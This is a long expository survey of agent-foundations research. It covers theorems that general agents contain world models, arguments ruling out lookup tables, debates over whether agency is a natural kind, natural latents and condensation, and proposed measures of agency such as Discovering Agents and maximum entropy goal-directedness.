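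Suppose a program decides whether to bring an umbrella by looking at a barometer. In ordinary weather it only needs to know that a low reading goes with rain. If it is then told that the needle is stuck on "low", a program that knows only the correlation will bring the umbrella every day, but one that knows the needle doesn't cause rain will ignore the reading. If the program also responds correctly to other changes, such as a change in the weather or a faulty barometer, we can infer from its decisions which way the causes run. The proof works by gradually varying the mixture of changes and finding the points at which the program's best decision switches.

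The theorem assumes that the agent receives a description of each change and that no single decision is best under all of them. Its main version also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine how good the decision is. Deciding whether to bring an umbrella fits this assumption, because the decision has no effect on the weather. Most tasks we want agents to do don't fit it, because they require the agent to change things.

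### Reading a world model out of behaviour

Richens and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 by testing an agent on many goals in one unchanging world. They wanted to know whether intelligent behaviour could emerge without an internal representation of the world, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 on the grounds that the world is its own best model. They conclude that sufficiently general agents need such a representation.

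The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. At least two actions are available, every state can be reached from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal consists of one or more alternative sequences of things to bring about, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. Its depth *n* is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving every goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

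The term "world model" covers anything from video generators to learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of each probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. They prove that an agent's choices determine an estimate whose error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

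The proof works by asking the agent to place bets. Suppose a robot's building has a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes and then swings shut again. To find this probability from the robot's choices:

1. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left and then has to push the door ten times and have it open at most *r* times, or it can turn right and has to have it open more than *r* times.
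2. See which way it turns.
3. Repeat this for different values of *r* until you find where it switches.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the more probable alternative.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
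| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect robot switches at 3, so the door's probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes in the goal, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306. The robot doesn't have to push the door, because its first turn reveals its choice. A robot whose success rate may be only half the best possible could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so its choices give a less precise estimate of the probability.

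Longer goals make up for poor performance. For this door, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.065 for a perfect agent at depth 101, and the same maximum error at depth 1,001 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. The formula is less informative about rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the maximum error at depth 101 would be about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the door opens at all.

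The theorem holds only for goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals at the very next step, its choices put no useful limits on any of the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which of two buttons is more likely to open the door, but it presses the same button whether the chances are 30 and 20 per cent or 90 and 80.

It also matters that the world stays the same. An agent that plans for new goals needs to know that low barometer readings and rain occur together, but not which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

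This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, because the model it yields can predict what will happen. The proof recovers the true probabilities, but a variant recovers the agent's beliefs. If the robot wrongly thought the door opened on 80 per cent of pushes, and chose nearly the best action given that belief, it would switch at 8.

The competence assumption is demanding because the agent must be reasonably good at every goal the proof uses. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, yet the average error was low and fell with depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, but whoever questions the agent still needs a complete list of the world's states, which nobody has outside a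 small simulation.

### Extensions and objections

Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between turning left and turning right would still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. It would satisfy the definition with a failure rate of one half, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

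Cifuentes's procedure also works with much simpler goals, at least for agents that don't act at random. In the original procedure, a bet on ten pushes combines all 1,024 sequences of results. The new one compares just two sequences, such as "the door opens once" and "the door fails to open three times running". The sticky door has a 30 per cent chance of opening once and a 34 per cent chance of failing three times, so the robot bets on the failures. Four failures have only a 24 per cent chance, so against those it bets on the opening. These two choices place the probability that the door opens on a given push between about 0.28 and 0.32.

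The extension to agents that can't see everything holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so, strangely, an agent that can't see anything would still contain a model of the world. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can tell when it has reached them. The agent also has unlimited time, so it only needs to know which bet is better. After placing the bet, it can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times.

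If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might make the theorem false. This weakens the original result too, because it suggests the proof depends on an unusual kind of goal. A robot that is good at ordinary tasks might never have to compare "at most three openings in ten" with "more than three".

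*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent competent at everything is generally impossible in a world much bigger than the agent, and studies agents that are good only at some things. Their behaviour may contain little information about the parts of the world outside what they are good at, and a model recovered from that behaviour may be wrong about those parts. The objection resembles Demski and Garrabrant's complaint about AIXI, since an agent that is part of the world can't know every transition in it.

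An agent with a single goal also carries some information about its environment. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) calculates that a reward-maximising policy contains *n* log *m* bits about the world, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. This is about 46 bits for an environment the size of the one in the experiment. A complete world model would have to specify 1,900 separate probabilities, so a good policy for one goal leaves most of the world undetermined.

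### The lookup table

None of these theorems rules out a system that behaves like an agent but has nothing agent-like inside. The standard example is a giant lookup table, which lists every possible input with the right output. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* calls such a table a "GLUT" and illustrates it with multiplication. To multiply two numbers between 1 and 100, a program can calculate the answer each time or look it up among 10,000 stored answers.

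An agent could be a lookup table that lists what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Such a table could do everything the best agent does without predicting or comparing anything when it acts. The theorem about world models also applies to it. In the sticky door example, the table's choice would switch at 3 because whoever filled it in put the switch there. The table does contain the probability, but only as a pattern spread over many separate entries.

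Such a table would be enormous. If an agent receives one yes-or-no observation per step, there are about 10³⁰ possible observation sequences after 100 steps. Altair therefore proposes to limit the length of the program. A short program that does well for a long time can't list its responses one by one, so it has to exploit some regularity in the world. He hopes to show that the system must become more agent-like as the running time and performance increase and the permitted length decreases.

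If the length limit is too strict, say ten lines of code, no program will do well. Altair suggests allowing at least enough length for a program that really is an agent. The environments also have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a program that always followed the left-hand wall would solve them all without being an agent in any interesting sense.

Altair would like to be able to work out the minimum amount of agent structure inside a trained model from how many parameters it has, how long it ran and how well it did. He doesn't yet call the idea a conjecture, because he hasn't defined "agent structure" or most of the other terms in it. He also allows that some programs might perform perfectly with no agent structure at all.

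Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) works out how small a table can be. Each entry needs a code that distinguishes it from the others, and the best codes give the shortest labels to the most frequent entries. If a table has *m* entries in total, and the *i*-th distinct string appears *n*ᵢ times, its length in bits is at least

$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i}$$

Harwood imagines a black box containing a program of one million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever you type. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a lookup table of one million bits has room for about 31,500 inputs with their outputs. Once the box has given more correct answers than this, it can't be a lookup table. For a program of a trillion bits, you would need about 14 billion correct answers to rule out a lookup table.

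Commenters objected that the line between a table and a calculation isn't sharp, since a program might take the remainder after dividing by ten and then look it up in a small table. Harwood accepted that such hybrids exist, but thought that a program which takes the remainder has already captured something important about the function. Another commenter asked why the difference matters if the outputs are the same. Harwood answered that two AI systems can behave identically on every training input and differently on new ones, and that knowing how each works helps predict this. His answer seems right, but the result excludes only one kind of non-agent, and he calls it a "very weak" theorem of the type he wants.

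Winter Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026) rules out tables in a different way, by considering a world that keeps gaining new states and goals. In Cross's setting, a table has a finite list of entries and one default action for everything else. As the world grows, more and more situations are missing from the list, so in the long run the table does no better than a system that always takes the default action. A system whose performance grows faster than that of every system that always takes the same action therefore can't be a table.

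Cross then shows that the systems in the proof must contain at least two different loops. These systems are finite automata, simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If only one action were the response to infinitely many inputs, the machine would be equivalent to a table with that action as its default. So at least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. With finitely many states, this is possible only if the machine loops through some of them, and the loops for the two actions must be different.

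The proof derives structure from behaviour, but the structure is very simple. A machine with two states, which takes one action if the last symbol was 0 and another if it was 1, already has two such loops. Cross admits this is far from being an agent, and suggests extending the proof to more powerful machines or adding assumptions about the environment.

A proof about the other parts of Altair's agent would have to make distinctions that the present theorems don't. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), which addresses a different question, distinguishes the information a system has from the computation it performs. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent has information about how the world works, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. They also supply the goals, so their procedure can't show what a system would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. The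 theorems are compatible with a competent system keeping its values in one identifiable place or mixing them with everything else it has learned. They are also compatible with a system that never searches through possible plans.

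## Whether there is one concept of agency to find

Theorems about the internal structure of agents would be most useful if agency were a single thing, because one theory could then cover people, companies and trained networks. If "agent" is only a convenient label for many different things, researchers could prove results about each of them without ever agreeing on a definition.

### Momentum or fitness

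Richard Ngo gave the dispute its usual name, "realism about rationality", in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He meant a mindset that treats reasoning and intelligence as "more like momentum than like fitness". An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a short list of traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its environment.

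Ngo doubted agent foundations. He thought people with this mindset would find it natural that a simple framework describes all intelligence, or that contradictory preferences are bad even for someone who never loses anything because of them. He didn't claim that all these ideas were false, but he expected less from mathematics here than in other subjects because human, animal and neural network intelligence is messy.

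One defence responds to his example by pointing out that biologists have a mathematical theory of evolution, even though no equation describes a badger. Similarly, there could be a fairly simple theory of which coastlines a planet can have, even though nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa. A theory of intelligence would likewise be about possible minds in general. The mess in a particular mind would come from its hardware, surroundings and the accidents of its history.

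Abram Demski defended agent foundations research without endorsing realism about rationality. He thought rationality was more like biological fitness than momentum, but that this made little difference to the case for the research. He argued that biologists before Darwin had good reason to want an explanation of the similarities among animals, whether or not it would be as exact as physics.

A sceptic answered that people build complicated things by stacking precise concepts. A programmer who adds two numbers can ignore the underlying circuits because addition practically always works. A concept that gives only rough predictions can't support many layers, so we could learn little from a rough theory of rationality about a real AI system several layers away. Demski pointed out that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for instance in the theory of why animals help their relatives.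 This is a fair example, but that theory is only one layer above fitness.

Demski and the sceptic disagreed more about how precise a theory must be to help engineers than about how unified rationality is. According to the wiki page, people even dispute what the disagreement is about. Ngo has since come to hold a view very close to the one he set out to doubt, which fits his later claim that a better paradigm than expected utility remains to be found.

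### Whether real agents inherit the simplicity of ideal ones

In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, one participant offered a reason to expect a unified theory. They argued that a theory of agents with limited computing power should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limit rises, just as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. Cole Wyeth replied that a clean theory of limited agents should have this property if it exists, but that the argument does not show that one exists.

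Wyeth is right about the logic. Shannon's ideal chess player can be described in a few lines because it just searches the whole tree of moves. Practical programs should get closer to perfect play as computers become more powerful, but the best program for a given computer can still be extremely complicated. The same is true of simpler tasks, such as multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. The number of steps in the schoolbook method grows like *n*³. Mathematicians have found methods that grow like *n*^2.8 and *n*^2.4, but the faster ones are more complicated.

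This example still offers some support for a unified theory. The exponent is a simple idea, and it describes how hard the task is for any method, including methods nobody has invented. A theory of agency could similarly describe how well any agent with certain resources can do, without specifying how it does it. Such a theory would play a role like that of thermodynamics in Wyeth's comparison of agency with life, where a few general limits apply to many different mechanisms.

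Wyeth also worries about where such a theory would stop. Agents invent theories, so a theory of agents keeps expanding to cover other subjects. If it includes probability, it is hard to say why it shouldn't include every useful statistical technique. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposed that the core consists of what a mind converges to over time, what determines its ultimate effects, and what remains when it modifies itself.

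Wyeth doubted that "what determines a mind's effects" has a clean answer, any more than "what determines the course of an ecosystem" does. Benson-Tilsen replied that an ecosystem is easy to knock off course and doesn't return to it, whereas a mind can aim itself. He also denied that irreducible detail prevents deep understanding. A laptop's operating system needs separate code for the mouse, the keyboard and the screen, but it has a layered design that people can follow much more easily than the machine code it compiles to.

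This is a good answer to the charge that agency is too messy to understand, but people designed the operating system in layers so that they could understand it, whereas minds produced by evolution or training were not designed to be understood. Benson-Tilsen's criterion also works only if minds eventually stop changing in some respects, because a mind that kept changing in every respect would have no core by this standard.

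### Whether agency is a natural kind

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects how the world is divided up, and not just the interests of the people who use it. Gold is a standard example, and weeds are a standard counterexample. A gardener needs the concept of a weed, but a botanist won't find anything that distinguishes weeds from other plants except that gardeners don't want them.

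The case against agency as a natural kind resembles Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit thought that whether someone is still the same person just consists in other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time. "The same person" is a useful summary of these facts in ordinary life, but it can fail in strange cases. "Agent" may similarly summarise facts about how a system maintains its boundary, models itself, processes information and acts. The summary works for people because these features usually occur together, but they might not in an AI system.

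People who overlook this can start treating the expected utility maximiser as the ideal agent and every real agent as an imperfect version of it. They may then predict that AI systems will become maximisers, when their only evidence is that textbooks introduce the maximiser first. As the violin and canoe example showed, an agent can avoid money pumps without ranking every pair of options.

One could reply that this standard for natural kinds is too strict. Following W. V. O. Quine, one could count any concept that is useful in a science, and agency would then qualify as well as many concepts in biology do. Evolution also gives us some reason to expect agency to be more than a projection. An animal that can move, sense and handle things does better if it can pursue goals in varied conditions, so selection should produce many goal-pursuing animals independently.

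The objection is strongest against the idea that one word must stand for one thing. Economists, lawyers and programmers all speak of agents, and a system can be an agent in one sense but not in another. The objection is weaker against the more modest hope that several important properties tend to occur together for a reason. Somebody could find that reason without first settling what a natural kind is.

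### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a frame of reference. They start from a widely used definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They then try to show that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these four conditions.

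The physicist Niels Bohr discussed a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, an engineer could count a learning program's whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice can affect some standard measurements, such as which strategy is best. To find the source of an action, an observer has to choose the variables in a causal model, and in some cases one reasonable choice reveals an agent and another doesn't.

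Goals are even harder to identify, because a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal. Whether a program with a fixed list of responses adapts depends on which changes we count, since it reacts to its input but never changes the list.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work. Even if they are right, a unified theory could still exist. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h relative to a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the platform. Speed depends on the frame, but physicists have a rule for converting it between frames.

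Researchers have no such rule for agency and no agreed way of choosing a frame, though Abel and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggest one could look for the frame that best predicts or explains the system. Until researchers settle this, two people who seem to disagree about the thermostat may both be correct, each under a different frame.

Not every frame is equally good. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant claimed that the separation between an agent and its surroundings exists only in our descriptions. Another pointed out that the bonds within a chair are far stronger than those between the chair and the floor it stands on, whatever concepts we bring to them. Similarly, when two people exchange comments online, far more information flows within each brain than between the two. These facts make some boundaries much more sensible than others, though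 they don't settle what to do about Bohr's stick.

Several theorems about agents avoid the problem by fixing the frame at the start. For example, Abel and Jonathan Richens also worked on the theorem that sufficiently general agents contain world models. This theorem takes the agent's states, actions and goals as given. It still holds, but it doesn't help someone who has a trained network and doesn't know where in it to draw the agent's boundary.

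### Natural latents

If observers can choose their own concepts, when will they be forced to choose the same one? John Wentworth and David Lorell have an exact answer for some concepts. Their answer concerns latent variables, or latents, which are quantities that a model uses to explain data but that don't appear in the data.

Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and flips it 100 times. One coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. You see the results but not which coin it is. The flips are related, since many heads early on make later heads more likely, and the coin's bias explains why. The bias is close to being a natural latent, which has to meet two conditions:

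- Mediation: once you know the latent, the parts of the data are independent. If you know the bias is 0.8, the first 99 flips tell you nothing more about the last one.
- Redundancy: you can still work out the latent if any one part of the data is missing. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 79 of the 99 remaining flips are heads, the odds are 4⁵⁹ to 1.

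The bias meets the first condition exactly. It very nearly meets the second, because a guess based on 99 flips is wrong only about once in 75 billion tries. The total number of heads fails both. If you know the total is 80 and have seen 99 flips, you can deduce the last one, so the flips are not independent given the total. And if you have seen 79 heads in 99 flips but don't know the last flip, you can't tell whether the total is 79 or 80.

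*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stronger form of redundancy, in which each part of the data must be enough by itself. A single flip falls far short of this condition because it identifies the coin only 80 per cent of the time. If we divide the flips into two batches of 50, however, leaving out one batch is the same as relying on the other, so the two forms of redundancy are equivalent. The majority in one batch points to the wrong coin about 1.3 times in a million.

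Another of their examples is a gas at thermal equilibrium. You can estimate its temperature very precisely from any reasonably large chunk. Once you know the temperature, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

### When one modeller's concept must appear in another's

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two modellers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the data and agree on how to divide them into parts. Each has a latent variable that makes the parts independent, but Bob's may look nothing like Alice's. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, someone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers.

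The reason is easiest to see with two batches of flips and no errors. Alice's latent can be worked out from either batch, and the batches are independent given Bob's latent. If Bob's latent left some doubt about Alice's, looking at the first batch would remove that doubt and so reveal something new about the second. Independence rules this out, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

For example, Bob might use the number of heads in the first batch as his latent. Given that number, the two batches are independent, because the order of the earlier flips doesn't help predict the later ones. The number also almost always identifies Alice's coin, since more than 25 heads indicates the 0.8 coin.

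The theorem also works in the other direction. Bob is allowed to use the complete record of the first batch as his latent, since someone who already knows the first batch learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first again. So if Alice wants her latent to be recoverable from any latent Bob might use, it must be recoverable from the first batch alone and, by the same argument, from the second alone, and only a natural latent is guaranteed to be recoverable in every case.

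Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate version matters more. For data in two parts it is

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the average number of bits you still need to identify Alice's latent once you know Bob's. On the right, ε_med measures how far Bob's latent falls short of making the parts independent, and ε_red is the number of bits still missing about Alice's latent after seeing one part. In the coin example, one batch of 50 flips leaves about 5 millionths of a bit missing. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, knowing it therefore leaves at most about 10 millionths of a bit missing about Alice's coin, out of the one bit needed to identify it.

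Wentworth and Lorell work through a less tidy case. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She usually gets the same answer, but not if the bias is close to one half. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about the other batch's answer, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

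Sometimes there is no useful natural latent. Two single flips of the original coin match 68 per cent of the time, so they are related, but neither is enough to identify the coin. If Bob used the first flip as his latent, no one could recover Alice's coin from it.

The theorem's guarantee is also limited, because Bob's latent can be an enormous record of raw data that contains Alice's concept only in the sense that a person could calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to talk would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. They expect many systems to represent natural latents more directly, but they base this on an intuition, not a theorem. The intuition is that a natural latent is the smallest latent that links the parts, so a system that can pass on only limited information would benefit from keeping it and dropping the rest.

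### Condensation

In most of what people think about, some facts matter to many observations and others to only a few, so a model with one latent per data set is too simple. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation uses many latents and labels each with the observations it contributes to. In his review, *Condensation*, Demski describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's.

Suppose three newspapers report only yes-or-no facts. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, and all are independent. All three papers report whether the government won a vote. Papers A and B are from the same city and also report whether the local team won. Each paper also reports one fact that the others don't. The total is five facts, or five bits of information.

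A model's score on a group of papers is the sum of the information in each latent that contributes to any of them. The score can't be lower than the information the papers contain, and a model is perfect if the two are equal for every group. One model here has a separate latent for each of the five facts, and another puts all five facts into a single latent that contributes to every paper.

| Papers | Bits they contain | Separate latents | Single latent |
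|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The single latent is no worse at storing everything, but it is wasteful for anyone who wants to know about paper C. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, uses this difference to explain the name. Compression mixes information together, whereas condensation sorts it into droplets, a few of which are enough to answer a typical question.

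*Elementary condensation* sums up the theory as the claim that any two agents who carve up the data well enough will agree on what the concepts are, which is roughly right but slightly too strong. Instead of recording whether the local team won, a second modeller could record whether the team's result matched the government's result in the vote. This model also scores perfectly, but its latent doesn't determine the first modeller's, because a match could mean two wins or two defeats. The modellers agree again once each adds the result of the vote. The theorem for perfect models is about bundles like these, each containing a latent and all the broader ones above it.

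*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, a post from a research residency, shows that a condensation gives you natural latents in the weaker sense, where one part of the data may be missing. To get one, you can pick any group of observations and collect the latents that contribute to more than one of them. For the three papers, these latents are the vote and the match, and you can lose any one paper and still find out both results.

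A condensation doesn't always give you a natural latent in the stronger sense. Paper C doesn't mention the match, so you can't recover both the match and vote results from each paper alone. You can recover the vote result, but it doesn't explain everything that A and B have in common. A natural latent in the stronger sense requires the group to have almost no finer structure of this sort, which is true of A and B by themselves. Conversely, any natural latent in the stronger sense gives you a very simple condensation with at most twice the error, so the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

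Perfect scores are rare, as are perfect natural latents. According to the same post, Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect models, which allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. In the September 2026 talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat presented an approximate uniqueness theorem, under which two models that satisfy certain conditions on information can be translated into each other with little loss.

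The match between natural latents and condensation is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the equivalence of the definitions of computability, which looked nothing alike. Both theories begin with latent variables and measure success in bits, so it is less surprising that one contains the other.

### What Alice and Bob must already have in common

The strongest reason to doubt that concepts are natural is that minds may agree on them because the minds are alike, not because any mind modelling the world would have to use them. Both theories assume that the modellers have the same observations, divided in the same way, which is a strong assumption to make about a human and an AI system.

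The two coins show that the concepts an observer needs can depend on its sensors and goals. Suppose Bob has a sensor that can't tell heads from tails but does detect whether each flip matches the one before. Both coins produce a match 68 per cent of the time, and any given sequence of matches and mismatches is equally likely with either coin. Bob could therefore model his data perfectly without the idea of two coins. A difference in goals could have a similar effect. If Carol sees every flip but is paid only for predicting matches, and has little memory to spare, she has no reason to keep track of which coin it is.

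A defender can reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob makes no predictions about heads. Wentworth and Lorell's modellers also don't have to share all their observations. They only need to share two parts of the world and predict them in the same way. A capable mind with poor senses can also build instruments. People have the concept of a radio wave even though they can't see one.

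The reply works best for quantities that show up in many different ways, such as temperature, and for minds that are curious or powerful enough to look for them. It doesn't help much with a mind that has no use for the concept, because the theorem applies only to modellers who explain the whole connection between the parts.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite empirical evidence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to form similar representations. This is good evidence that concepts often converge in practice, but poor evidence about the cause, because babies have much the same brains as their parents and many networks learn from words and pictures that people made. Networks trained on data that people had no part in producing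 would be a better test of the cause.

### Applying this to agency

Neither Wentworth and Lorell nor Eisenstat offers a theorem about agency itself. Such a theorem would require specifying what the parts of the data are.

They could be one system's behaviour at different times. Suppose you watch a driver on Monday and Tuesday and ask whether her goal is a natural latent. Her goal fails mediation, because her habits and her knowledge of the roads also connect the two days. It probably fails redundancy too, because, as with the route planner, one trip rarely reveals what a driver wants. A latent that did link the two days would have to combine her goals with her beliefs and habits. It would also describe only her, not what she has in common with a nematode worm or a company.

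The parts could also be different systems, each measured on how well it recovers from disturbance, plans ahead, keeps its boundary and so on. Condensation is more promising here because it works well on clusters. If a few members are enough to show where a cluster lies and how wide it is, modellers who meet Eisenstat's conditions should find the same cluster. So the participant who called agents a loose cluster and saw no need for a sharp definition could be right about the cluster, and agency could still be a concept that very different minds would share.

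This would at least turn part of the argument about natural kinds into something researchers could check. They would still have to select which systems and measurements to include, and if the people selecting them already have the concept of an agent, the selection alone might produce the cluster.

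## Applying the definitions to real AI systems

Checking whether agents form a natural cluster would require measuring real systems, and researchers disagree about whether that is worth doing yet. Some have already done so, using definitions precise enough to turn into tests of trained models.

### The dispute over experiments

Alex Altair writes in *Agent foundations* that being asked which experiments he plans to run feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He expects powerful agents to be deadly by default, so the harm from building one to study would far outweigh the value of the information. He also thinks current models don't display what he is trying to understand. In his view, decades of living among people have already given him the facts he needs, and these facts imply the answers, just as axioms imply a theorem before anyone has proved it. In chemistry, by contrast,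 everyday experience leaves far too many possibilities open.

Altair's model is the theory of computation. He doubts that Archimedes could have developed it, since nothing in his life would have suggested a general computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done so without first inventing the transistor. He also wrote that Turing was trying to help people build better computers. A reader replied that Turing had designed his machines to settle a question in pure mathematics, and Altair welcomed the correction. It helps his case in one way, because it shows that a theory can become useful without experiments or even a practical aim. But Turing was answering an exact question from Hilbert, and Altair doesn't have one yet.

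One critic responded that researchers can already study people and current AI models, which are easy to question repeatedly. The critic questioned why anyone should trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about either to describe the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. The critic also thought Altair was missing an important fact about the systems we want to align, namely how far they behave like agents at all.

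They also disagreed about what history shows. According to a popular story, a journalist asked Einstein what he would have done if Arthur Eddington's observations had contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. The critic pointed out that this is one story, and we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation could also be a lucky exception, one of the few intuitive ideas with a neat formal definition.

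A defender listed other successes of pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The defender agreed that such examples are picked because they succeeded, but noted that most experiments are forgettable too, and that a success rate doesn't measure how valuable the successes were. The critic answered that these ideas became reliable only because scientists later compared them with observations and threw out ideas that failed.

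Altair then narrowed his claim. He meant that running code on models wouldn't help with his current work, not that his theory would never have to be tested against reality. He plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims, which he didn't have after a little over three years.

The narrower claim is reasonable, because a theory has to exist before anyone can test it. But the critic is right that only evidence about trained models can show how far they behave like agents, and this evidence could help theorists choose between definitions. Another participant gave a small example of theory leading to a test. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, and the participant had predicted that a language model, without extra training, would be fairly good at forecasting data generated with the same weighting. It apparently was, though the participant called the evidence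 very loose.

### Would it act differently if the world did?

A measure of agency needs to be tested. It should give sensible results in clear cases, roughly agree with measures that work differently, and help predict what a system will do in new settings. We trust a thermometer for similar reasons. It reads higher in boiling water than in ice, agrees with other thermometers, and helps us predict whether butter will melt.

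*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change its price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

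The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. An experimenter can change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and see what it does.

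| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance that the mouse goes where it intends | Better step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | right |
| 10% | 75% | left |
| 90% | 25% | left |
| 10% | 25% | right |

A mouse that switches sides in this way is responding to how its steps lead to cheese. A mouse that always steps right does equally well in the first row, but only by luck. Kenton and colleagues give one algorithm that uses such experiments to draw a diagram of what influences what, and a second that uses the diagram to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve. This addresses a gap in Flint's definition of an optimising system, which doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent.

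Whether something is an agent by this definition depends on what you include in the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reward, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different world, while the finished policy stays fixed.

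A language model's weights are also frozen after training, but an experimenter can tell the model that two buttons have swapped functions. If the model then presses the other button, it has adapted without retraining. By this definition, a chat model could be more of an agent than a game-playing program that is far better at its task.

The definition works well for the rock and the firm, but it allows only a yes-or-no answer. The experimenter also has to list the relevant variables and distinguish lasting features of the world, such as how icy the floor is, from what happens in a single trial.

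### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat the question as one of degree. They follow Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if this helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better a goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

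$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; E_\pi\!\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

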